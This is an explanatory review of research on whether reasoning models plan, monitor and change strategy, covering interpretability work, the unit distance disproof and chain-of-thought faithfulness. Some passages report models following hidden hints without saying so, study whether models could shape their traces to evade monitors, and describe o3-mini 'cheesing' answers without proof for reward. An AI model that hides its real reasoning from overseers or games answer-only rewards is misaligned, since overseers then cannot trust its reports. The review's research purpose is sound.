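In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence that the internal states a model can report are largely the same ones it uses for reasoning it doesn't write out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a way to find, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to output that word, now or later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are most active at any point. The paper compares these patterns to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, where a small amount of information is available to many brain processes at once.

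To test reporting, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, the pattern for "soccer" was active. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby".

One test of reasoning used prompts that require an unstated step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" was active partway through the network. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, replacing the unstated step produced the matching new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

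The "spider" pattern might already have contained the answer 8, in which case the model wouldn't have needed the second step. The researchers therefore compared replacing the unstated step with replacing the answer. Replacing the step worked earlier in the network than replacing the answer did, which suggests that the model used the step before it computed the answer.

They also suppressed the most active patterns altogether. Under the heaviest suppression, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero, while Claude could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Written steps can apparently replace some of the intermediate results a model would otherwise hold internally, so a reasoning model may depend on this workspace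 less than a model that answers at once.

In one experiment that comes closer to showing control, Claude read that its last choice had made it happy or sad, then had to decide whether to repeat it or switch. Patterns for words such as "repeat" or "switch" became active inside the model, and swapping them reversed the decision. So an internal representation of a decision to switch can cause the model to switch. However, the prompt named both options and described the outcome, so the model didn't have to work out for itself that a change was needed.

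Limited evidence also suggests that models detect their own lapses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that when Claude had to avoid thinking about something, the forbidden concept often became active anyway, along with words such as "damn" and "failure". Anthropic interprets this as Claude recognising its lapse, but the summary doesn't show that Claude then did anything differently.

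Most of these experiments concern what a model is thinking about, such as spiders or soccer, rather than how well its reasoning is going. The method is also poorly suited to the second question because it lists single words without showing how they relate. If "wrong" appeared in the list, researchers couldn't tell which step it referred to.

### Whether changing approach helps

The clearest sign of control would be a model changing a failing approach and doing better as a result. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such changes in more than a million traces, collected at regular intervals during training. They used the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1 to train three small models on mathematics, and the smallest also on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving vehicles to free a blocked car.

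A shift here is a point where the model abandons one strategy for another, so rechecking a calculation doesn't count. A program first searched each trace for cues such as "wait" or "actually", and GPT-4o then judged whether the strategy had changed. Its judgements agreed well with those of human labellers. The method misses strategy changes that occur without such a cue.

Shifts appeared in only 6.31% of traces across all the trained models. The table gives the figures for each model and task.

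| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

For the smallest model, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report an overall accuracy of 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. This comparison is misleading because about five in six of the model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. In the more informative mathematics results, the gap was 18 points, but it shrank to about 8 when they compared traces on the same problem and allowed for the randomness setting. More than half of the mathematics gap therefore seems to come from other differences,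 mainly that shifts are more common on harder problems.

Even the remaining 8 points don't show that shifts lower accuracy. Models may shift more often when a trace has already gone wrong, and such a trace may be less accurate with or without a shift. To measure the effect of shifting, researchers would have to continue the same unfinished trace many times, with and without a change of approach. The results do show that shifts are too rare, and succeed too rarely, to explain much of these models' accuracy.

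On crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate, but this difference was no longer statistically clear after the same adjustment.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also use a stricter definition, for what they call an "Aha!" moment. The model must have failed the problem at every earlier stage of training and rarely shifted on it, and its traces with a shift must now be more accurate than its traces overall. Fewer than 2% of samples met this definition.

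Among the fifth of mathematics traces where the model was most uncertain, those with a shift were still 7.4 points less accurate than the others. The researchers measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words. If shifts were a response to difficulty, they should have helped most in these traces. Shifts were also, if anything, less common in more uncertain mathematics traces.

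### Triggering a second attempt

The researchers then ran the smallest model on each problem a second time, adding an instruction that began, "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in mathematics, but by less than half a percentage point on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

In mathematics, the second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Running the model again without the instruction would have produced about as many losses as gains, so the instruction had an effect. But the model started with more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones, and about 23% of each group changed. At the same rates, a model that got more than half the problems right would lose accuracy by reconsidering every answer.

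This makes it important to choose which answers to reconsider, and uncertainty can help. The gains were larger when the first attempt had been uncertain, so a program could improve the model's results by measuring uncertainty and requesting a second attempt only when it was high. But the program would be doing the monitoring and deciding when to try again. There was little sign that the models' own shifts depended on uncertainty.

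These findings come mainly from small models that were still weak after training. For DeepSeek-R1, the paper inconsistently reports shifts in at most 0.25% of traces in one place and 4.96% in another. The paper is therefore poor evidence about how often or how well full-scale reasoning models change approach.

### Instructions about the trace itself

Control can also mean following an instruction about how to reason. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reports how well 13 reasoning models followed instructions about the form of their traces, such as writing only in lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models did worse when they reasoned for longer, and one model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

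The models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, which shows monitoring without control. OpenAI considers this weakness good for safety, because a model that can't shape its trace on request may also be unable to hide its intentions from people who read it.

Low scores on controlling the form of reasoning are weak evidence that a reasoning model couldn't change its strategy if it recognised the need to. A model can solve a problem equally well in capitals or lowercase, so training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward control over which it uses. Instructions about method seem to work better. Cui and colleagues' strategy instructions changed how ordinary language models solved problems, and a ban on brute force changed at least the solutions o3 wrote up.

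### Judging an answer and judging an approach

The best-supported part of metacognition in models is the ability to judge whether they know an answer. Ackerman's game experiments found modest effects in models from several companies, with controls for many of the simpler explanations. There is also evidence that models can report some internal states, though unreliably. Evidence linking this to better problem solving is still missing.

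There is hardly any direct evidence on whether models can judge if an approach is worth continuing, as Schoenfeld's experts did. A model might be good at this and still do poorly in Ackerman's games, or the reverse. The rare and mostly unsuccessful shifts that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found suggest that small models are bad at it. This supports the control version of the sceptical claim for those models but leaves the question open for stronger ones.

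The strongest systems of late 2026 may well do better. Ackerman's and Lindsey's experiments cover models released up to August 2025, and both found that newer or more capable models tended to have more of the abilities they tested. The workspace paper includes some analyses of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but comparable results for the leading models of autumn 2026 don't seem to be public yet. OpenAI has said it will report how well each new frontier model controls the form of its reasoning trace, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that won't measure whether the model can tell a promising approach from a hopeless one.

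## What mathematicians found in the reasoning of two OpenAI models

A mathematician who knows a problem well can read a model's trace and judge whether its approaches were worth pursuing. Two groups of mathematicians have commented on the reasoning of OpenAI models, about a year apart. The first group read complete traces, more than half of which ended in a wrong answer. The second wrote about a single success, the disproof of a famous conjecture, for which OpenAI has published only an edited version of the trace.

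### Twenty-nine traces from o3-mini

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and models have become much better at it since 2025. For *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked fourteen mathematicians to assess 29 attempts at these problems by o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model on its high effort setting. OpenAI ran the model and sent Epoch the raw reasoning traces, which it normally hides. The model got 13 of the 29 right, but this isn't a fair estimate of its accuracy, because OpenAI used its own software and sent Epoch only some of the traces.

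All the mathematicians found the model extremely knowledgeable. On about 66% of the traces, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for recalling relevant results. Some problem writers had deliberately hidden which techniques a solver would need, but the model still often found the right theorem. So it was responding to more than the surface wording, as experts do.

One reviewer called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" with a mathematician's curiosity, and said it looked for quick experiments to help it understand a problem. It also did long computations and wrote code. Song and colleagues' list of heuristics includes this kind of exploration, so the traces don't support the literal claim that reasoning models lack problem-solving strategies.

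The model put much less effort into proof. In one case, it reached a correct conjecture by informal reasoning and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing". It is bad mathematics, but a reasonable strategy when a model is rewarded only for its final answer. Cheesing affected a substantial minority of the correct answers.

About 75% of the traces contained hallucinations. The model misremembered terms and formulas, left placeholders for details it couldn't recall, and tried to open web pages that didn't exist. Only about seven traces had no hallucinations, so at least six of the 13 correct answers came from traces that did. In those cases, the model must have recovered from the errors, or the answer didn't depend on them.

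The comment most relevant to strategy came from a reviewer who found that the model had a few favourite ideas and made no real progress after trying them. The reviewer would have expected a professional in the field to look for another way to frame the problem, even if that failed. Another reviewer compared the model to a keen graduate student who has read widely but can't extend the material or apply it in a new way. Some traces ended in loops, with the model repeatedly saying it had finished and then going back to check its arithmetic.

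The model may have stalled because of poor control or because it had no other ideas, and a reader of the trace can't easily tell which. The survey doesn't count how often the model stalled, and it has no traces from people working on the same problems. Each reviewer read about two traces, so a striking remark may describe only one or two attempts.

### Counting pairs of points at distance one

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With five points, the maximum is seven pairs. Nobody knows the exact maximum for large n, so mathematicians study how fast it grows as n increases.

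If n points lie in a row, one unit apart, n − 1 pairs are at distance 1. A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about 2n such pairs, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. Erdős did better by making the grid finer, as the Understanding AI newsletter article *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains. If the spacing is 1/5, a point five steps to the right is one unit away, and so is a point three steps right and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 neighbours at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/√65, it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

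The number 65 works well because of how it factorises. Mathematicians can write the grid point a steps across and b steps up as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Numbers of this form are called Gaussian integers, and some ordinary primes split into two factors among them, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one of the factors of 5 by one of the factors of 13 gives a neighbour. There are four such products, and rotating each by 90, 180 and 270 degrees brings the total to 16. Including the prime 17 would give 32 neighbours with a spacing of 1/√1,105, and also including 29 would give 64 with a spacing of 1/√32,045.

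A finer spacing takes more points to fill a given area, and if the grid is too small, many neighbours lie outside it. On a grid of 16 by 16 points, for example, a spacing of 1/5 gives 976 pairs, while the finer spacing of 1/√65 gives only 912. Roughly, each new prime p doubles the number of neighbours but requires p times as many points, and p grows with each new prime.

Erdős's grid therefore has about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that the exponent falls towards 1 for every arrangement. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is much higher, about n^(4/3).

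### Number fields of growing degree

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof shows that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The proof doesn't give a value for δ, but Sawin (2026) soon showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that the exponent can be 1.014. At that rate, multiplying the number of points by 10^50 raises the guaranteed number of neighbours per point about fivefold. The advantage appears only for enormous n. A similar pattern of 1,345 points, illustrated in Understanding AI, has 5,916 pairs, fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points.

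The new arrangement replaces the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number fields. A number field extends the ordinary fractions with solutions to a polynomial equation, and its degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2, because each has two parts, a and b. In a field of degree 2f, the integers form a grid in 2f dimensions, which can be projected onto each of f planes. The construction uses fields in which a step of length 1 in one projection has length 1 in all of them. Projecting the grid onto a single plane therefore preserves these unit distances.

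A larger field also lets a single prime split into more pairs of factors. The prime 101 splits into one pair among the Gaussian integers, but into f pairs in suitable fields of degree 2f. Each pair gives another choice when building a neighbour, so the number of neighbours can keep doubling without using larger and larger primes.

To see why this changes the exponent, suppose that each extra plane multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and doubles the number of neighbours per point. After f planes, there are n = 1,000^f points, each with 2^f neighbours, or about n^0.1. The number of pairs then grows like n^1.1, and the exponent doesn't shrink as n increases.

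Two effects could cancel the gain. The integers of a larger field may be more thinly spread, as measured by the field's discriminant. The factors may also be ideals, a generalised kind of number, and only some combinations of ideals correspond to actual numbers in the field. The class number limits how many combinations are lost this way. A theory that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 gives infinite sequences of fields in which each effect grows by at most a fixed factor per plane. The construction then only needs enough choices per plane to outweigh both effects.

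*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof along these lines. Its example uses only the prime 101 and gives an exponent about 6 × 10^−38 above 1, which is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. Nearly all the components of the proof were already known. The main novelty was to let the degree of the field grow without limit.

### What the published reasoning contains

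OpenAI describes the chain of thought it published as "abridged". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, it is a rewritten summary, and OpenAI did not release the model's original output. The published version therefore can't show how often the model backtracked, repeated itself or made mistakes. At best, it shows which ideas the model considered and what reasons it gave.

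Alon and colleagues quote a passage from the model's reasoning that begins with the observation that the best arrangements can always be built from algebraic numbers, although the degree may be enormous. Someone trying to prove the conjecture would see the enormous degree as a difficulty. The passage instead suggests that it may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and that number fields deserve a closer look.

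If the editing preserved the substance of this passage, the model changed its approach and gave a reason based on the structure of the problem, which is a strategy in Pólya's sense. The reviewer who complained about o3-mini's favourite ideas wanted to see this kind of reframing.

The number theorist Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper, noticed that the model spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. He suggests that the explanation is some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots, and a predisposition to attempt constructions. These have different implications for strategy, because a model that always prefers constructions would seem to have chosen well whenever a conjecture was false, but would waste time with the same approach when it was true. Showing that this model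 chose well would require traces from both kinds of problem.

The prompt could also have influenced the choice. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, two researchers report that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problem seem easier. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the prompts, training data or computing resources, according to Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing quoted in Smithsonian magazine.

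Shankar also says that the model moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics. When it reached the crucial idea, in a paragraph that opens with "Suppose optimistically that", it worked towards the proof quite methodically. This is very different from the loops in QwQ's attempts at the game of 24, and it suggests that the model could tell a promising approach from the others, which is the part of metacognition with the least evidence so far. Supposing that a useful object exists and asking what would follow can also be a form of working backwards, but the companion paper quotes too little of the paragraph to show whether it was one here.

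Some of the model's other choices were less good. It built its fields in steps of degree three, and in one line of its reasoning it mentioned "nuisances" that arise with steps of degree two. Alon and colleagues found that degree two is slightly simpler. The model also used many primes and balanced their number against the drawbacks, although a single prime is enough. Its approach worked, and people then found an easier one, a step that Pólya called looking back.

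The nine mathematicians were commenting on a success, whereas Epoch's reviewers had many failures to explain. The task also required a full proof, so the model could not guess a conjecture and move on without proving it. The difference from o3-mini is large enough to suggest real progress, but part of that difference comes from comparing a selected success with a mixed set of raw traces. Quanta Magazine also reports that one of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI, which is a possible conflict of interest.

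### Why people had missed the construction

Erdős's grid already uses the simplest number field of the right kind, so trying another field is natural. Will Sawin, another of the nine mathematicians, explains why this looks like a dead end. The obvious method is to fix one larger field and take more and more of its integers, but every choice of field gives the same rate of growth as Erdős's grid. The improvement appears only when the size limit stays fixed and the degree of the field grows.

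A solver who drops every idea that brings no early improvement would therefore drop this one. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a varying family of fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He had also thought of increasing the degree, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. A mathematician has to decide how large the primes and the region of points should be, and how much splitting to require, with little intuition to help. Tsimerman thinks AI systems may have an advantage because they can work longer in such conditions without getting overwhelmed.

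Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, lists four conditions a mathematician would have had to meet to find the model's construction: spending a lot of time on the problem, seriously trying to disprove the conjecture, believing that other number fields were worth exploring, and knowing enough class field theory to finish the argument. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four. Bloom attributes the model's success to patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. He calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own.

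Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like those who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one together for about as long as they spent studying the model's. But they had no particular reason to look. Daniel Litt makes a related point, that people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

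Others give the model more credit for ingenuity. Shankar considers it capable of "original ingenious ideas", and Noga Alon calls the solution an outstanding achievement. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. But he had first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. According to Smithsonian magazine, Sawin told Gizmodo that people could have come up with the idea but hadn't, and that the achievement was "somewhere in between" solving an impossible problem and nothing.

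### Whether long search is enough to explain it

Gowers offers a way to make the question more precise. His research group measures the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If those hints take k bits, an expert without them could search through all 2^k possibilities instead. The group's rough measure is 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to complete the proof with the hints.

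For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests that the hints might begin like this:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but with prime ideals of bounded norm (that is, with factors that stay small).

Sawin supplied the third hint and thought that an expert would probably still have substantial work to do. The first hint chooses between two options, so it nominally contains one bit. But an expert who gives the conjecture only a 5% chance of being false would need about 4.3 bits to be directed towards that possibility. Gowers thinks the hints are fairly short in total, although he calls this wild speculation. There would be 32,768 possibilities to try if the hints totaled 15 bits, and about a trillion if they totaled 40.

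Long search is a serious explanation when the set of hints is short, because a patient solver who knows the relevant mathematics could reach the right combination without special insight. But this is a search through strategies, such as "look for a counterexample" and then "generalise the known construction", whereas Qwen tried one arithmetic expression after another in Countdown. The stronger sceptical claim, that models only make low-level attempts, fits the published reasoning poorly.

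OpenAI's figures limit how much luck could have been involved. The company says a general-purpose model produced the proof while being tested on a collection of Erdős problems, with no outside program to search through proof strategies. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing time. According to Understanding AI, the chart shows that the internal model succeeds only about half the time, even with the largest token budget.

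Succeeding in half of attempts at the largest budget is a high rate for such a hard problem. If the attempts are independent, at least one of four would succeed 94% of the time. In the opinion essay *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca argues that the result came from the same process that produces a model's false statements, and that this time the output happened to be true. The success rate weakens that argument, because it is too high to be luck, at least on this problem. vzocca objects that nobody knows how many attempts failed, but concedes that the hardest fact for the argument is that the model produced the proof in one shot.

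The figure covers one problem, which OpenAI selected because the model had solved it. As Wood points out, the result doesn't show all the times that AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. It also doesn't show whether the model knew which of its attempts had succeeded, because mathematicians checked the proof. vzocca claims that the model had no way to know, but the evidence doesn't establish that. In Ackerman's games, models had at least some information about which questions they would get right.

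Better results with more computing time also don't show whether a model uses strategies or only searches, because more time helps both a solver that tries possibilities at random and one that explores a few well-chosen approaches in depth.

Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. So GPT-5.5 seems to have had most of the necessary knowledge and technical skill but needed help choosing a direction. That would be an example of the control version of the sceptical claim in a strong model, though how good an example depends on how much of the idea was in the hint.

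Patience and wide knowledge explain well how the internal model came to consider an idea that people had neglected, but they don't explain as well why it stayed with that idea when the obvious version brings no improvement. Shankar's description suggests that the model recognised the idea's value, but he was describing the trace of a successful attempt. In the half of attempts that failed, the model may have worked just as methodically on something useless, or reached number fields and dropped them. Traces from those attempts would help distinguish good judgement from lucky persistence. Gowers saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explores possible hints less efficiently than people do, but he added that much more thinking might lie behind each written step.

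### The results of August and September 2026

OpenAI published less direct evidence about the reasoning behind its later results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents results by an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. Finding all ten results would have cost about $2,000 in tokens at the prices of an existing OpenAI model. Each result came with a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and with "a model’s narration of its thinking process". Like the abridged chain of thought from May, a narration may leave out failed attempts.

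The following month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The published material includes a write-up, a paper and a Lean formalisation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), doesn't mention reasoning traces. It says that the group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once, and that the solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started. It puts the total output for work on this problem at about 130 billion tokens.

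People and outside programs made some of the strategic choices. OpenAI's researchers told some groups of agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well and others to prove that they can break down, so no agent had to choose between proof and counterexample. When the agents solved a related problem, the researchers moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The researchers also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to other groups. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance. Even complete traces from that group's agents would therefore show only part of how the whole system chose its approach.

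## How to test for a strategy, and what each kind of evidence can show

A trace is evidence of a strategy only if the written steps are related to how the model reached its answer. Researchers assume this when they count strategies in traces or judge a model's approach by reading one. They can avoid the assumption by designing problems on which different strategies would lead to different results, and they can test it by editing the trace or examining the network's internals. Each method is prone to different kinds of error.

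| Method | What it detects | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Version of the claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling traces | How often each kind of step appears in the text | Strategy words with no strategy behind them, such as "wait" before a repeat of the same idea | A strategy that has no label in the scheme, or that the model doesn't write down | Absence |
| Expert reading | Whether the approach suited the problem | Good judgement read into a success that somebody selected or edited | A sound approach that looks odd to the reader | Absence; also control, if the traces include failures and problems that need different approaches |
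| Designed problems | Whether results vary between problems as a strategy would predict | A remembered method, or a shortcut that the designer overlooked | A slip in carrying out the right strategy, or too few tokens | Absence and control |
| Editing the trace | Whether the written steps affect the answer | A changed answer because the edit confused the model | An unchanged answer because the model repaired the edit | Causal |
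| Inspecting the network | Plans and intermediate results, written or not | A concept that is active but plays no part in the answer | A mechanism that the tool can't pick up | Absence; also causal, in single cases |

A single clear example is enough against the absence version, but not against the control version, which concerns choices across many problems.

### A count depends on the labels

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns a trace into a graph. Each step gets one of eight labels, such as planning, reasoning, assumption or reflection, and each link between steps gets one of 14, such as "infer", "verify" or "backtrack". Pairs of people labelled 31 traces independently and agreed closely. Gemini models then labelled 1,260 traces from five models, three of them reasoning models.

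*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) classifies reasoning steps using a scheme from education that sorts thinking into six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. A language model labelled the traces of seven reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people. Applying made up 27% to 44% of the steps, depending on the model, while creating always made up less than 1%.

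Neither scheme has a label for working backwards. Suppose a model solves the puzzle of getting from 1 to 100 by writing, "I'll start from 100. It's even, so the number before it was 50. That's even too, so before it came 25." ReasoningFlow would label this as a planning step followed by reasoning steps with "infer" links, and would label a solution that starts at 1 and doubles the same way. In Bloom's taxonomy, each halving counts as applying. The decision to start from 100 might count as analysing, but it can't count as creating, because the instructions reserve that label for a "genuinely new path" and Pólya recommended working backwards in 1945. Under Song and colleagues' list of heuristics, the same text would count as working backwards.

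The tiny share labelled "creating" therefore doesn't show that reasoning models lack strategies. High agreement between labellers doesn't strengthen the case that they do, since it shows only that different people apply the scheme in the same way.

ReasoningFlow captures some strategies. Lee and colleagues found 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 patterns in which a model assumes one possibility after another, which is a kind of search. This ratio is about what we would expect if models mostly search, but many of the problems may not have called for a proof by contradiction. The automatic labels for links are also fairly rough, with an F1 score of 65% against human labels.

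The graph is more useful for tracing what happens to mistakes. About 80% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer, and only 14% led to a wrong answer. This may explain how o3-mini got some FrontierMath problems right in traces full of hallucinations. It also means that counting the errors in a trace exaggerates how badly the model is doing.

Labelling the final write-up instead of the trace also changes the results. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues classed 18.8% of the steps in traces as evaluating, but only 5.4% of the steps in the answers that followed. Anyone who has only a model's final solution, as Han and colleagues had for o3, will miss most of the checking.

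### The argument against reading traces as thought

Better labels won't help if the text isn't a record of reasoning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop describing it as one. They accept that models get more answers right when they write intermediate text, but deny that this shows the text means what a human reader takes it to mean. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the answer, so it doesn't directly train a model to write valid steps. The model has also learned from a lot of human writing, so it would write "hmm" and "aha" in the right places whether or not it had just realized something.

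Their best evidence comes from mazes. A standard search algorithm called A* finds a shortest path by repeatedly exploring the most promising position it hasn't yet tried. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on mazes together with A*'s trace (the record of its search) and the resulting path. A* follows exact rules, so a program can check every step in a trace the model writes, which nobody can do for the rambling text of DeepSeek-R1. Whether a model's trace was valid was only loosely related to whether its path was correct, especially on kinds of maze missing from the training data.

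They then trained other models on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the search trace from a different maze. These models found paths about as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a model trained on swapped traces, but its traces remained almost entirely invalid. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that a consistent pattern in the text matters more than what the text means.

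Trace length was no better a guide. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces for an open field with no walls, and in many cases it reached the length limit. Length had seemed to follow difficulty on mazes like those it was trained on.

This is strong evidence that intermediate text can help a model without being true. It is weaker evidence about large reasoning models, which solve many kinds of problem and didn't learn by copying the records of an algorithm. The content of the trace clearly mattered in four-in-a-row, where deleting parts of it could change the move. Kambhampati and colleagues also accept that some passages may correspond to reasoning, but argue that a reader can't rely on finding them.

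Much of the evidence that reasoning models wander comes from reading their traces, so anyone who rejects traces as evidence of strategy use must also reject them as evidence of wandering. For example, if a sentence about working backwards doesn't show that the model worked backwards, then 90 returns to the same two ideas don't show that it was going round in circles.

### Evidence that traces leave out the real reasons

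Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. The usual test is to put a hint in the prompt, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B", and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models often follow the hint without mentioning it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for reasoning models.

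Such a test gives one result for a whole trace. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step instead. They had the model finish a trace 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The difference between the two rates is the step's importance. In one geometry solution, two remarks looked almost equally promising but had very different effects. The model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which did not change the rate. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the rate rose from about 52% to 94%.

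Few steps mattered. For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, fewer than 2% changed the rate by more than 10 points, and the share was even lower with thinking on. Language models that read the traces were bad at identifying these steps. After special training, they did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but on correct ones they scored 0.065 to 0.10, when the highest scores possible given measurement noise were 0.51 to 0.64. Reading the text was therefore little help in finding the moment when a model reaches the solution, which is what someone looking for strategies most wants to identify.

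Du and colleagues repeated the hint test with 100 stories in which the model had to judge whether the author had behaved badly. The share of traces containing at least one step that mattered fell from 58% without a hint to 15% with one. When given a hint, the model gave the suggested verdict 95% of the time, so the verdict was evidently fixed before the model wrote its reasons.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a step has no effect on the solution. If a model always works out that 25 comes before 50, restarting it just before that step changes nothing, because it will write the step again. The measure finds points where the solution could have gone differently, and a reliable strategy might have no such points.

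Real steps may be hardest to tell from invented ones in reasoning models. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested seven open models, which either solved a mathematics problem or were given the correct answer and told to justify it. The researchers could distinguish the two kinds of trace in all seven models, but the traces differed least in models trained on a reasoning model's traces.

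Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how faithful a trace is. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that different measures have given conflicting results on the same data. Lee and colleagues found a related problem in a QwQ-32B trace. They measured how hiding one step affected the wording of later steps, and compared these effects with the links between steps in the text. The strongest effects matched those links little better than a rule that joined each step to its nearest neighbours.

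### When the model has to write its work down

Following a hint takes no reasoning, so a model can do it whatever its trace says. The main reply to the evidence on unfaithful traces is that a model can't do this on hard problems. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it writes the next token, so a longer calculation has to pass through the text. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, as finding that traces tend to be faithful when a model can't do well without them.

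Du and colleagues' results fit this. On easy school mathematics, many traces contained no step that mattered, while on AIME problems almost every trace contained at least one. They also found that thinking mode helped mainly by producing more traces with a good chance of success from the first step, and concluded that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began. That conclusion is too strong, because the model wrote out its reasoning in all 50 continuations. A high success rate at the start shows that the model solves the problem reliably, but it may still need the text to do so.

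*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats unfaithful traces as a problem to fix, not a reason to stop studying how models reach their answers. It recommends that researchers who use traces as evidence test and report whether the traces are faithful. It also points to training methods that make a model's answer depend more on its written steps.

The reply works better for search than for strategy. A model that tries 500 combinations has to write most of them down. But deciding to start from the goal is a single choice, which may take no more computation than recognising that the goal is an even number. A model could make that choice inside the network and write only the steps that follow. So even on a hard problem, the text is likely to include the work but may not include the reason for doing it that way.

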